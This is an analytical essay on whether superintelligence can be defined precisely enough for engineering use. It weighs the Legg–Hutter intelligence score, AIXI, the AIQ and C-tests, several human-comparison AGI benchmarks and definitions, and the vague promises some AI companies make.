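An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would score very low because it can only play chess, which has little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to write. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because the table helps a little in a vast number of environments.

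### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already defined AIXI, the agent that maximises this score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with a starting probability of 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that made the observation likely and lowers the others. Before each action, it considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

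AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. Any intelligent player will say yes by the thirteenth note, but in this game the questioner then shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. AIXI still has the highest score because the score is a weighted average across environments, and adding the shooting makes the game's program longer, which reduces its weight.

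Nobody can build AIXI or calculate a score exactly. To be sure of K for an environment, a tester would have to rule out every program shorter than the best one found. Some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of them. The tester can still estimate K by running all programs in parallel for longer and longer and recording the shortest one that has worked so far. Suppose the search finds a 40-bit program after a minute and a 31-bit program after a year. The estimated weight of that environment rises by a factor of 512. The estimate can only rise, and it approaches the true weight from below, but the tester never knows whether a shorter program is still to be found.

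*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives conditions under which a program can approach an agent's expected reward from below too. When both can be approached this way, a tester can eventually confirm that a system's score is above a threshold, if it is. If it isn't, the tester may never find out, because the estimate could still rise. An acceptance test has to end at a definite time, so it can't use the exact score.

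*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that even this sort of approximation fails for AIXI itself. One reason is that choosing AIXI's action requires determining whether two actions are exactly equal in value, which no finite calculation can do in general. The problem disappears for an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best. A program can then keep revising its choice until it settles on a near-optimal one, though it does not indicate when it has done so. Leike and Hutter think an ideal that such programs cannot approximate would be useless for guiding practical research.

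### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Veness point out that a language like Lisp, which is built around lists, has short programs for environments made of lists, while a language like Prolog has short programs for environments with logical rules. Suppose there are only two environments, a sorting game and a logic puzzle. Their shortest programs are one bit and three bits long in a list language, and three bits and one bit long in a logic language. (Real programs are much longer.) Agent A earns 0.9 in the sorting game and 0.2 in the puzzle, and Agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8.

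| Language | Weight of sorting game | Weight of logic puzzle | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List language | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Logic language | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2125 | 0.4375 |

Agent A's 0.475, for example, is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.2. The ranking reverses in the second row, although neither agent's behavior changes.

A well-known theorem limits how much K can differ between two languages. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through an interpreter, so switching languages adds at most the interpreter's length to K. A hundred extra bits hardly matter when compressing a large file. In the Legg–Hutter score, however, K is an exponent, and a hundred extra bits can shrink an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. The two languages in the table differ by only two bits.

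Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the programming language could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Leike and Hutter, proves how large the effect can be. It starts from any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, and describes an environment that behaves normally until the agent deviates from the policy, then gives zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter then construct a language in which this environment has a very short program, and so a large weight. An AIXI built on that language follows the policy unless it already expects almost no reward. Because it never deviates, it never learns that deviating would not actually end its rewards.

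An AIXI built on one language can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when a tester uses another. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some language. Leike and Hutter also describe a language that gives 99.9% of the weight to one environment, in which the first action determines whether the agent gets full reward forever or none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever else it can do. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

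No honest tester would pick such a language, and Leike and Hutter call their own constructions unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. One proposed rule requires short interpreters between the chosen language and some ordinary one. But a rigged language that makes AIXI follow a given policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs, and the interpreter in the other direction is also fairly short if the policy is simple. Leike also notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that the rule just moves the choice to the ordinary language. Markus Müller tried to find a natural language by studying how easily languages simulate one another, but he found that the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist.

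An engineer can avoid this by specifying the language, just as a braking requirement specifies a road surface. The score is then definite, even if nobody can calculate it. But the choice of language determines how much each task counts, and someone would have to justify that choice to the customer.

Some critics doubt that simple environments should count for more in any language. Dominitz and Manski (2025), economists who study decisions based on incomplete data, write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also note that people differ enormously in what they call simple. In decision theory, a person who doesn't know the true state of the world can rule out any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Several options usually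 remain, and Legg and Hutter's weighted average is one rule for choosing among them, but no single rule is best.

Some preference for short programs is unavoidable, because only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, and infinitely many weights can't add up to a finite total unless they shrink toward zero. They can shrink at different rates, however. Under Legg and Hutter's rule, an environment with a 100-bit program can't change any agent's score by more than 2^(−100). A faithful simulation of a particular hospital would need a far longer program, so a system that failed completely there would lose a negligible part of its score. A hospital that wanted to buy the system therefore couldn't rely on the score to tell whether it would work there.

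### Approximate scores

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their software generates random programs in a slightly extended version of BF, a language with eight commands, and uses each program as an environment. Every extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so a plain average over the sample already favours simple environments, and the software doesn't need to calculate K. It discards any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a round, which removes those that would run for ever.

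An agent that acts at random scores zero by design. Legg and Veness ran five learning programs through the AIQ test, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. In games of 100,000 rounds, the programs ranked in the expected order, with a simplified version of AIXI first. It no longer ranked first in shorter games, apparently because its complicated model of the world takes longer to learn. Changing the number of symbols or the order of the outputs made little difference, which is some evidence that small changes to a sensible language are harmless. But Legg and Veness tried only one language, and they call the measure's dependence on it perhaps the "most worrying potential problem". The agents were very simple by today's standards, so ranking them sensibly is weak evidence that AIQ would rank modern systems sensibly.

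José Hernández-Orallo has taken a different approach since 1998 with the C-test, in which people or machines continue sequences of letters. An easy item is a, d, g, j, with the answer m. An item's difficulty combines the length of a program that generates the sequence with the logarithm of the program's running time, and including the running time makes the measure computable. The test excludes any item that has a rival answer of similar complexity. For example, it excludes a, b, b, c, c because the next letter could be c, if b appears twice and c three times, or d, if every letter after a appears twice.

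*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes the latest version, which replaces the miniature computer behind the original test with a language model. A phrase such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" now serves as the program. The phrase takes fewer bits if the model assigns its words a higher probability after seeing the start of the list. Models with about 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, were enough to check very hard items. Across twelve language models, success fell as calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' ability scores on the test had a correlation of 0.76 with a general index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. The test also contains checked items too hard for the strongest of the twelve, GPT5Sol. The difficulty of these items spans about 190 bits, and each bit doubles the expected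 search for an answer.

This is an advance for anyone planning an acceptance test for superintelligence, because it lets a weak examiner set and mark questions that no existing system can answer. But continuing a sequence is still a narrow task. Legg and Hutter objected that the original C-test is passive because nothing the test-taker does affects what happens next, and the new version shares that limit. It also uses a model trained on human writing to settle the choice of language. That is reasonable if the customer cares about human knowledge, but it gives up the aim of a scale favouring no culture or species.

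### Bennett's and Adams's objections

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that the whole approach is mistaken because it treats intelligence as a property of software. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that interprets it, and f₃ is the environment in which it succeeds or fails. If a mechanic swaps the wires to a robot's wheels, software that used to steer the robot through a door may steer it into the wall. Bennett concludes that any claim about the performance of f₁ alone is subjective. He calls the mistake "computational dualism", after René Descartes, who believed that an immaterial mind moved the body through the pineal gland. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, makes the same criticism of a rival measure by the AI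 researcher François Chollet.

Bennett is right about AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved that whether it is the best possible agent depends on the language. The objection matters less to an engineer, who buys and tests whole systems. Legg and Hutter define an agent as anything that turns a history of observations and rewards into actions, even a person pushing buttons. A robot with its software, processor and wheels can therefore be the agent, and it becomes a different agent with its own score after the mechanic swaps the wires.

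Bennett proposes replacing the score with a definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. This comparison requires no weights, but it can't rank two systems when each can complete a task the other can't, which is usually the case. Bennett also replaces the preference for simplicity with a preference for the policy that constrains behaviour least while still completing the task, and reports that this improved generalisation by 110% to 500% in experiments on binary arithmetic. Bennett's upper bound on intelligence holds only for a fixed "vocabulary" of facts that the system can represent, so a specification would have to fix the vocabulary instead of the programming language.

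Keith Adams argues more bluntly, in an essay for the venture capital firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, that no concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to intelligence in a way that would let anyone prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test for it. Taken literally, this is false, because Legg, Hutter and Leike have proved theorems about such a concept. But Leike and Hutter's main theorem is that a suitable choice of language can rank almost any program near the top for intelligence, which supports Adams's suspicion that the word has no fixed technical meaning.

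Adams prefers to discuss computational hardness, which concerns how much time and memory any possible program needs to solve a problem. Planning the shortest round trip through a list of cities is one of a large family of problems, called NP-complete, that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Cryptographers rely on hard problems to keep messages secret, and Adams suggests that people who fear powerful AI should base their barriers on hard problems too, since a superintelligence would face the same limits as everyone else.

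Adams acknowledges that nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack efficient solutions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how hard such problems are, among the recent products of AI systems. It also notes that many limits of this kind describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well in practice. A delivery company, for example, needs a good route but not necessarily the shortest one. Hardness also can't replace a measure of intelligence, because it ranks problems rather than the systems that solve them. It suits a narrow safety requirement, for instance that no system shall be able to forge a bank's digital signature.

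### A limit and a direction

Legg and Hutter offer their formula as a definition of intelligence, not a test for it. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is roughly a sequence with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so people run a battery of statistical tests. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing the battery, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter would keep the ideal definition of intelligence and look for better tests. Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg and Hutter, use the score as grounding rather than literally. They compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't supply a recipe for a modern combustion engine.

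The comparison with thermodynamics gives the Legg–Hutter definition too much credit. Engine designers can calculate that no engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin will turn more than half of its heat into work. Nobody can calculate the maximum Legg–Hutter score, or how far a given system falls below it. The human score is unknown too. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses. The formula doesn't provide the human score or the margin needed to define superintelligence as greatly exceeding human intelligence.

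A mathematical definition can still help with a design target. A team that has settled on a programming language for the test can run AIQ on two prototypes and keep the better one. Legg and Veness found that their simplified AIXI scored higher when it spent more effort on planning, so the measure can guide design. But brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains, and Genewein and colleagues concede that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

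A contract could set a minimum AIQ or C-test score as an acceptance test and specify the language, the number of samples and the time limits. The system would then either pass or fail, but the buyer would need separate evidence that a high score predicts good performance on the system's intended work.

The score is a poor basis for a safety requirement because it measures only how much reward an agent earns, not how the agent earns it. A ceiling on the score wouldn't help much either, because a system that was very good at designing pathogens but useless at everything else would score about as low as Deep Blue.

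The exact score would fail as a legal trigger because no regulator could compute it. If regulators used an approximate score, a company just over the threshold could propose another language that put it under, and a court would have no mathematical reason to prefer the regulator's choice. Legislators could name a language in the statute, much as they set a weight limit for trucks, but they would need evidence that the resulting score was related to the danger.

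## The view that superintelligence can be defined by comparison with human performance

Nobody knows what Legg–Hutter score a person would get, so the score can't show whether a machine has passed the human level. In a more common approach, a tester chooses some tasks, measures how well people do them, and calls a system superintelligent if it does much better. On this view, Bostrom's definition is vague, but an engineer can fix it by naming the people, the tasks and the margin.

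Comparison with human performance suits an acceptance test best, because it produces a judgement on a finished system. Some researchers also use it to track progress towards a design target. Most of them have defined AGI rather than superintelligence, but their choices matter for both, because anyone who defines superintelligence as far beyond human ability has to measure human ability first.

### Percentiles of human performance

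*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades systems by how many people they outperform. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms every human. Each grade has a narrow and a general form. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the scheme in which the chess program Stockfish is a narrow superhuman system and a general superhuman system is an artificial superintelligence.

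Percentiles cannot distinguish between systems that outperform every human, which is the level where superintelligence is supposed to begin. A chess program that beats the world champion in 51 games out of 100 and one that wins all 100 both outperform 100% of people. Bostrom's definition requires a system to "greatly" exceed human performance, but Morris's top grade has no such requirement, so a system could reach it by narrowly beating the best person in each field.

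The scheme also omits details that a tester would need. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out that it doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to measure human performance. Morris told the magazine that choosing the tasks was still "an active area of research". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think "narrow" and "general" are too few categories and propose five grades of generality. A system that had mastered sixty out of a hundred professions would fit neither of Morris's two categories well.

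*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of these missing details. The team, which includes Morris and Legg, divides cognition into ten faculties, among them perception, attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and an independent body would check the tasks and results. The resulting profile would show what share of the people the system beats on each faculty. Much of the test material doesn't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking.

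Burnell and colleagues' reference group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want the sample to cover a wide range of ability while including people whose schooling has prepared them for real-world tasks. This group is sensible for judging whether a system is as capable as people generally are, but poor for defining superintelligence, because a sample of 1,000 such adults has only about a one-in-ten chance of including anyone from the top ten-thousandth at a given task. A system could beat the whole sample and still lose to the best specialists. Good's definition depends on the maximum performance across everyone alive, but Burnell and colleagues say that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability, and that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify.

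A rule that requires a system to beat the human median on every faculty is stricter than it looks. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true share is higher because people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Even so, a system that beats the median on all ten is more evenly capable than most people in the sample.

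### A battery of tests for an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The paper adapts tests of these abilities for machines. For example, a grader might ask whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, or play two rhythms and ask whether they are the same.

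Each of ten abilities is worth ten percentage points, and 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
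| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Developers have since released much stronger models, so the table illustrates the method better than it measures current AI. Both models scored zero for memory storage, which means that neither could keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide such a gap. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They also describe their equal weights as one of many possible choices.

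Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. But they expect different graders to arrive at different scores, so a buyer and seller using the definition in a contract would need to agree on a grader in advance.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want to measure the abilities themselves, without the workarounds that developers use to cover for weak ones. They call these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model may search the web because it can't reliably recall facts. A customer may not care whether an answer came from memory or from a search, which is consistent with INCOSE's advice to leave the implementation open. But a workaround matters when it fails, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that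 a long context window, which developers use as a substitute for long-term memory, ultimately fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery can't identify a superintelligence because it only measures performance up to the level of an educated adult. A system that scored 100% could become far more capable without its score changing. Their paper defines superintelligence in Bostrom's words and offers no test for it.

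### Learning, paid work and general relativity

François Chollet measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills, rather than how many it already has. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which compares definitions of AGI, describes his ARC-AGI tests as puzzles that people find easy and that resist memorisation and brute force. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24% of the private tasks. By April 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2 under different rules.

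The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 unfamiliar game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, these all involve novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%. Those results date from spring 2026 and don't cover later models.

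GPT-5.5 was therefore close to the top of one ARC test and close to the bottom of the next at about the same time. This is partly because developers can prepare once they know what kind of puzzle to expect, so the organisers have to invent another kind. An acceptance test of this sort has to name the version, since scores on different versions aren't comparable, and someone has to keep the tasks secret until the test. Chollet's definition allows for ability above the human level, unlike a battery that ends at the educated adult, because a system could learn a new game in a tenth or a hundredth of the moves that a person needs.

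*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also puts learning first, but rejects human performance as the natural reference point. It argues that evolution gave people a collection of specialised abilities, and that the most capable machines need not share them. It proposes instead a system that adapts quickly to important tasks, including ones that people can't do. A tester would still need to know which tasks are important. For tasks that people can do, calling the system "superhuman" also still requires a comparison with human performance.

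OpenAI's charter defines AGI by paid work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closer to what many customers need than a battery of rhythm tests, but "most" can be measured in several ways, including by hours and by wages. Suppose 100 people work equal hours, 60 of them for $20 an hour and 40 for $50. A system that outperforms only the better-paid group covers 40% of the hours and 62.5% of the wages. The measure also changes as the system succeeds, because work that a machine does cheaply may soon stop being valuable. Some forecasters deal with this by counting the work that existed at a fixed date. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold of more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, which includes any role a system could do, even if no one has adopted the system.

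*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) classifies AGI definitions by the choices they make about what counts as intelligence. One choice is whether to measure economic value, as OpenAI does. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar also measure it, with a test that requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Another is whether physical tasks count. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to make coffee in an average American home, whereas Morris's levels exclude physical tasks without explaining why. Definitions also differ over whether a machine must think like a human or only get the results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that all of these choices depend on what someone considers worthwhile, and that researchers often present them as purely technical. In engineering terms, they are questions of validation,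 because a definition based on paid work can be precise enough to test and still be wrong for a customer who wants help caring for relatives.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested a test in which a developer trains a system only on what people knew in 1911 and sees whether it can derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Physicists could recognise success immediately, and the task measures discovery, which most test batteries do not. However, the training data would be difficult to verify, since a single later textbook among millions of documents could reveal the answer. A pass would also be only one success in one field, whereas Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A machine could derive general relativity and still be unable to run a school. Failure would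 not prove much either, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed.

### Outperforming a whole research field

Morris's top grade requires a system to outperform every individual. Genewein and colleagues, in *From AGI to ASI*, set a higher standard and define an artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less.

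The definition includes a date because better tools and education make human performance "a moving target". Without one, people could eventually match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Experts limited to 2010 technology couldn't do that within ten years. Genewein and colleagues specify the people, the tools, the time allowed and the date, all of which Bostrom left open.

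The comparison would be hard to run. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 experts, one problem takes 200,000 person-years of human work. At $100,000 per expert per year, that costs $20 billion. The earlier acceptance test of 59 randomly chosen tasks would take about 11.8 million person-years and cost about $1.2 trillion. The experts would also have to have no knowledge gained since 2010.

Genewein and colleagues call their definitions informal and don't offer the comparison as a test. They say they don't need an exact threshold because they treat intelligence as a continuum and want only a clear gap between AGI and superintelligence. Their definitions are enough for a design target or a research agenda, but an engineer who wanted an acceptance test would have to replace the imaginary experts with something observable.

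When a machine solves a problem that a field has worked on for a decade without success, the field's past attempts can sometimes serve as the human side of the comparison. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated, computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about quantum computing that had been open for more than a decade. But that conjecture never had tens of thousands of experts working on it. Open problems are also a biased sample of tasks because, by definition, people have failed to solve any of them. Solving them doesn't show that a system can match a good hospital or a large engineering firm at what they already do well.

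Genewein and colleagues also consider defining a system as superintelligent when it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping it. This would be easier to test, because the people could use today's technology and the tester could run the same system with and without them. It also wouldn't require specifying a margin. However, showing that people add nothing takes more evidence than showing that they add something, since a small test can miss a small contribution. Genewein and colleagues reject the definition because it may set a much higher standard, and because readers might wrongly conclude that people had become obsolete, even though people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

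The choice between individuals and groups matters a lot because nobody is an expert in everything. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses separate terms for systems that compete with average people and with experts, and reserves "full" AGI for a system that does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. Such a system would outclass any single person, even if it never beat the best specialist in any field. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. A specification that requires a system to be "better than the best human" must therefore state whether that means the best person in each field or the best all-rounder.

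For some tasks it is unclear what "better" means, whichever people the tester chooses. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) raises this problem for games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. Suppose two negotiators bargain over deals worth $100 each. One takes $70 from each deal but drives away a fifth of the other parties, averaging $56. The other always splits the money evenly and averages $50. The hard bargainer earns more, but the two sides together get only $80 on average instead of $100. The paper's definition of a superhuman AGI relies partly on experts to judge whether the machine's strategy is below average. It also requires the machine to outperform a human in only one game, provided that it is never outperformed in the others, a much weaker requirement than Good or Bostrom had in mind.

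### Outperforming expert teams by a standardised margin

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a definition of superintelligence that testers could apply. Its scale rises from fixed automation at level 0 through "full AGI" at level 4 to superintelligence at level 5. Testers group tasks into families, each covering one domain, and score the quality of every attempt from 0 to 1. The system and teams of human experts work under the same price caps and other constraints.

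To reach level 5, the system must beat the expert teams in every family by a standardised margin:

margin = (system's average − experts' average) ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √number of tasks)

The tester publishes the required margin in advance, and Chojecki suggests 2. Suppose the system averages 0.86 and the experts 0.80, and the differences between them on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.20. On 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.20 ÷ √25 = 0.04, so the margin is 0.06 ÷ 0.04 = 1.5 and the system fails. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.02, so the margin is 3 and the system passes, although neither its performance nor the experts' has changed.

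The rows below use the same standard deviation.

| System's average lead | Number of tasks | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5 | 1.7 | Fail |
| 0.06 | 25 | 1.5 | Fail |
| 0.06 | 100 | 3.0 | Pass |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 2.0 | Pass |

A lead of 0.01 can pass while a lead of 0.15 fails, because the formula measures how certain a tester can be that the system is ahead at all, and that certainty grows with the number of tasks. With enough tasks, even a trivial lead can count as superhuman. The formula doesn't measure whether the system is *far* ahead, which Bostrom's definition requires when it says "greatly".

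The number of tasks matters even more when a system has to pass in every family. Suppose the system's true lead is 0.06 in each of twenty unrelated families. With 100 tasks per family, it has about an 84% chance of passing in a given family, but only about a 3% chance of passing in all twenty. With 400 tasks per family, it would almost certainly pass in all of them.

An engineer could fix the rule by stating a minimum lead and requiring confidence that the true lead is at least that large. On 100 tasks, a measured lead of 0.06 is consistent with a true lead from about 0.02 to 0.10, so it wouldn't show that the true lead is at least 0.05. Dividing the lead by the standard deviation alone would also help, because the result in the example would be 0.3 however many tasks the tester used. Neither fix removes the limit that the top of the quality scale puts on the lead. If experts average 0.80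 and the maximum is 1, no system can lead by more than 0.20, so the tasks need to be hard enough to leave room for a large lead.

The definition's comparison group may consist of expert teams "or best-in-class automated baselines", so a system might qualify as superintelligent by beating other machines, without ever being compared with people. One condition requires the full margin in every family and also coverage of at least 95% of families. Chojecki acknowledges that the first requirement makes the second redundant and keeps the 95% as a reminder. But the proof in the same paper that a level-3 system will eventually reach level 5 requires only 95% coverage. A developer and a regulator could therefore disagree about whether a system that passed in 19 families out of 20 qualifies.

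Outperforming people is only one of six conditions for Chojecki's level 5. The others concern coordination, cost, and how well the system improves itself and adds new tools. A machine that far outperformed every expert team but never revised itself would meet Bostrom's definition but not qualify for level 5. Chojecki also combines ten general scores into an index by taking their weighted geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined their ten abilities this way, GPT-5 would have scored 0% instead of 57%, because it scored zero on long-term memory.

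Despite these faults, Chojecki's scale is closer to a specification than the other definitions in this group. It provides a formula, a threshold fixed in advance, rules against gaming and a list of records to publish. It is also precise enough for readers to check it and find its mistakes.

### One claim and several verdicts

Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by running one claim through several of them. The claim was that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The procedure, called DAF-AGI, sorts definitions by what they measure, and it gave these results:

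| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on selected tasks | Can pass, if the selected tasks count as broad enough |
| Replacement of paid work | Undecided without evidence that systems replace workers |
| Morris's levels of performance and generality | Does not pass; the systems are only "emerging" |
| A psychometric battery | Does not pass; the systems have severe gaps, especially in memory |
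| Efficiency in learning new skills | Does not pass; the best ARC-AGI-2 competition entry scored 24% |

A sixth position, that AGI has no single correct definition, led to no verdict on the claim. The claim could be certified only under the family of definitions based on selected tasks. Aguilera Briones traces the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests the demanding standard of Hendrycks and colleagues. But the claim requires success on only some tasks, and whoever makes it can choose which ones.

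The study is a demonstration rather than strong evidence. Aguilera Briones wrote the claim, chose and grouped the definitions, and did all the scoring, and says that independent raters still need to try the procedure. The setup also partly determined the result, since a claim about performance on many tasks is likely to do best under a definition that measures exactly that. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.5's later ARC-AGI-2 score supersedes the figure behind one of the failures, although its ARC-AGI-3 score would have supported the same verdict. These limits don't affect the logical point that two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

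DAF-AGI also records who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the rules. Engineers usually settle these questions in the contract, and the answers matter more when a verdict is worth billions. Aguilera Briones designed the criteria for public verdicts on whether a system qualifies, and accepts that other uses would need different criteria. A definition that triggers safety measures, for example, should tolerate some false alarms.

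A real dispute followed the same pattern in September 2026, when Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus co-authored Hendrycks's definition, but according to Forrester he then argued from a different list of ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI. Since Huang hadn't said what standard he was using and Marcus had used two, more test results alone couldn't have settled the argument.

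An announcement that superintelligence had arrived could cause the same confusion. A system might narrowly beat the best individual in every field, but lose to large research organisations and never add a tool or revise itself. It would be a superintelligence on Morris's scale, but not under Genewein and colleagues' definition, because it loses to the organisations, or under Chojecki's, because it doesn't improve itself. If a contract required "superintelligence" without specifying one of these definitions, a court would have to choose.

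## The view that builders need no definition in advance

Most companies that name superintelligence as their goal have no customer waiting to accept or reject the finished system. They build a model, check whether it beats the last one, and decide what to try next. On this view, they don't need a definition until they are much closer to building superintelligence, and perhaps nobody will ever need one. This view mainly concerns superintelligence as a design target, and it is harder to defend when the same companies announce results or promise safety.

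### What four companies have promised

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has the simplest plan. In August 2025 its website listed "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", without a definition, a date or a test. Sutskever's one checkable promise, which he made to Bloomberg according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, was that the company would release nothing else first. But if SSI releases a product, the promise implies that it is a superintelligence, and a sceptical buyer would have no agreed standard for disputing that.

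SSI also plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while its safety "always remains ahead". An outsider could check this only by measuring safety and capability on a common scale, as engineers compare a bridge's strength with its load. Sutskever has said he means "safe" as in nuclear safety. But SSI's statement has no figure like the ones nuclear engineers use, such as the US regulator's benchmark of less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

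OpenAI's 2026 policy paper on the "Intelligence Age" defines superintelligence, according to The Decoder, as AI capable of "outperforming the smartest humans" even when they have AI to help them. This addresses one of the details an engineer would need, which tools the people may use, but it doesn't specify which AI. People who could use the superintelligence itself would match it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their experts to the technology of 2010.

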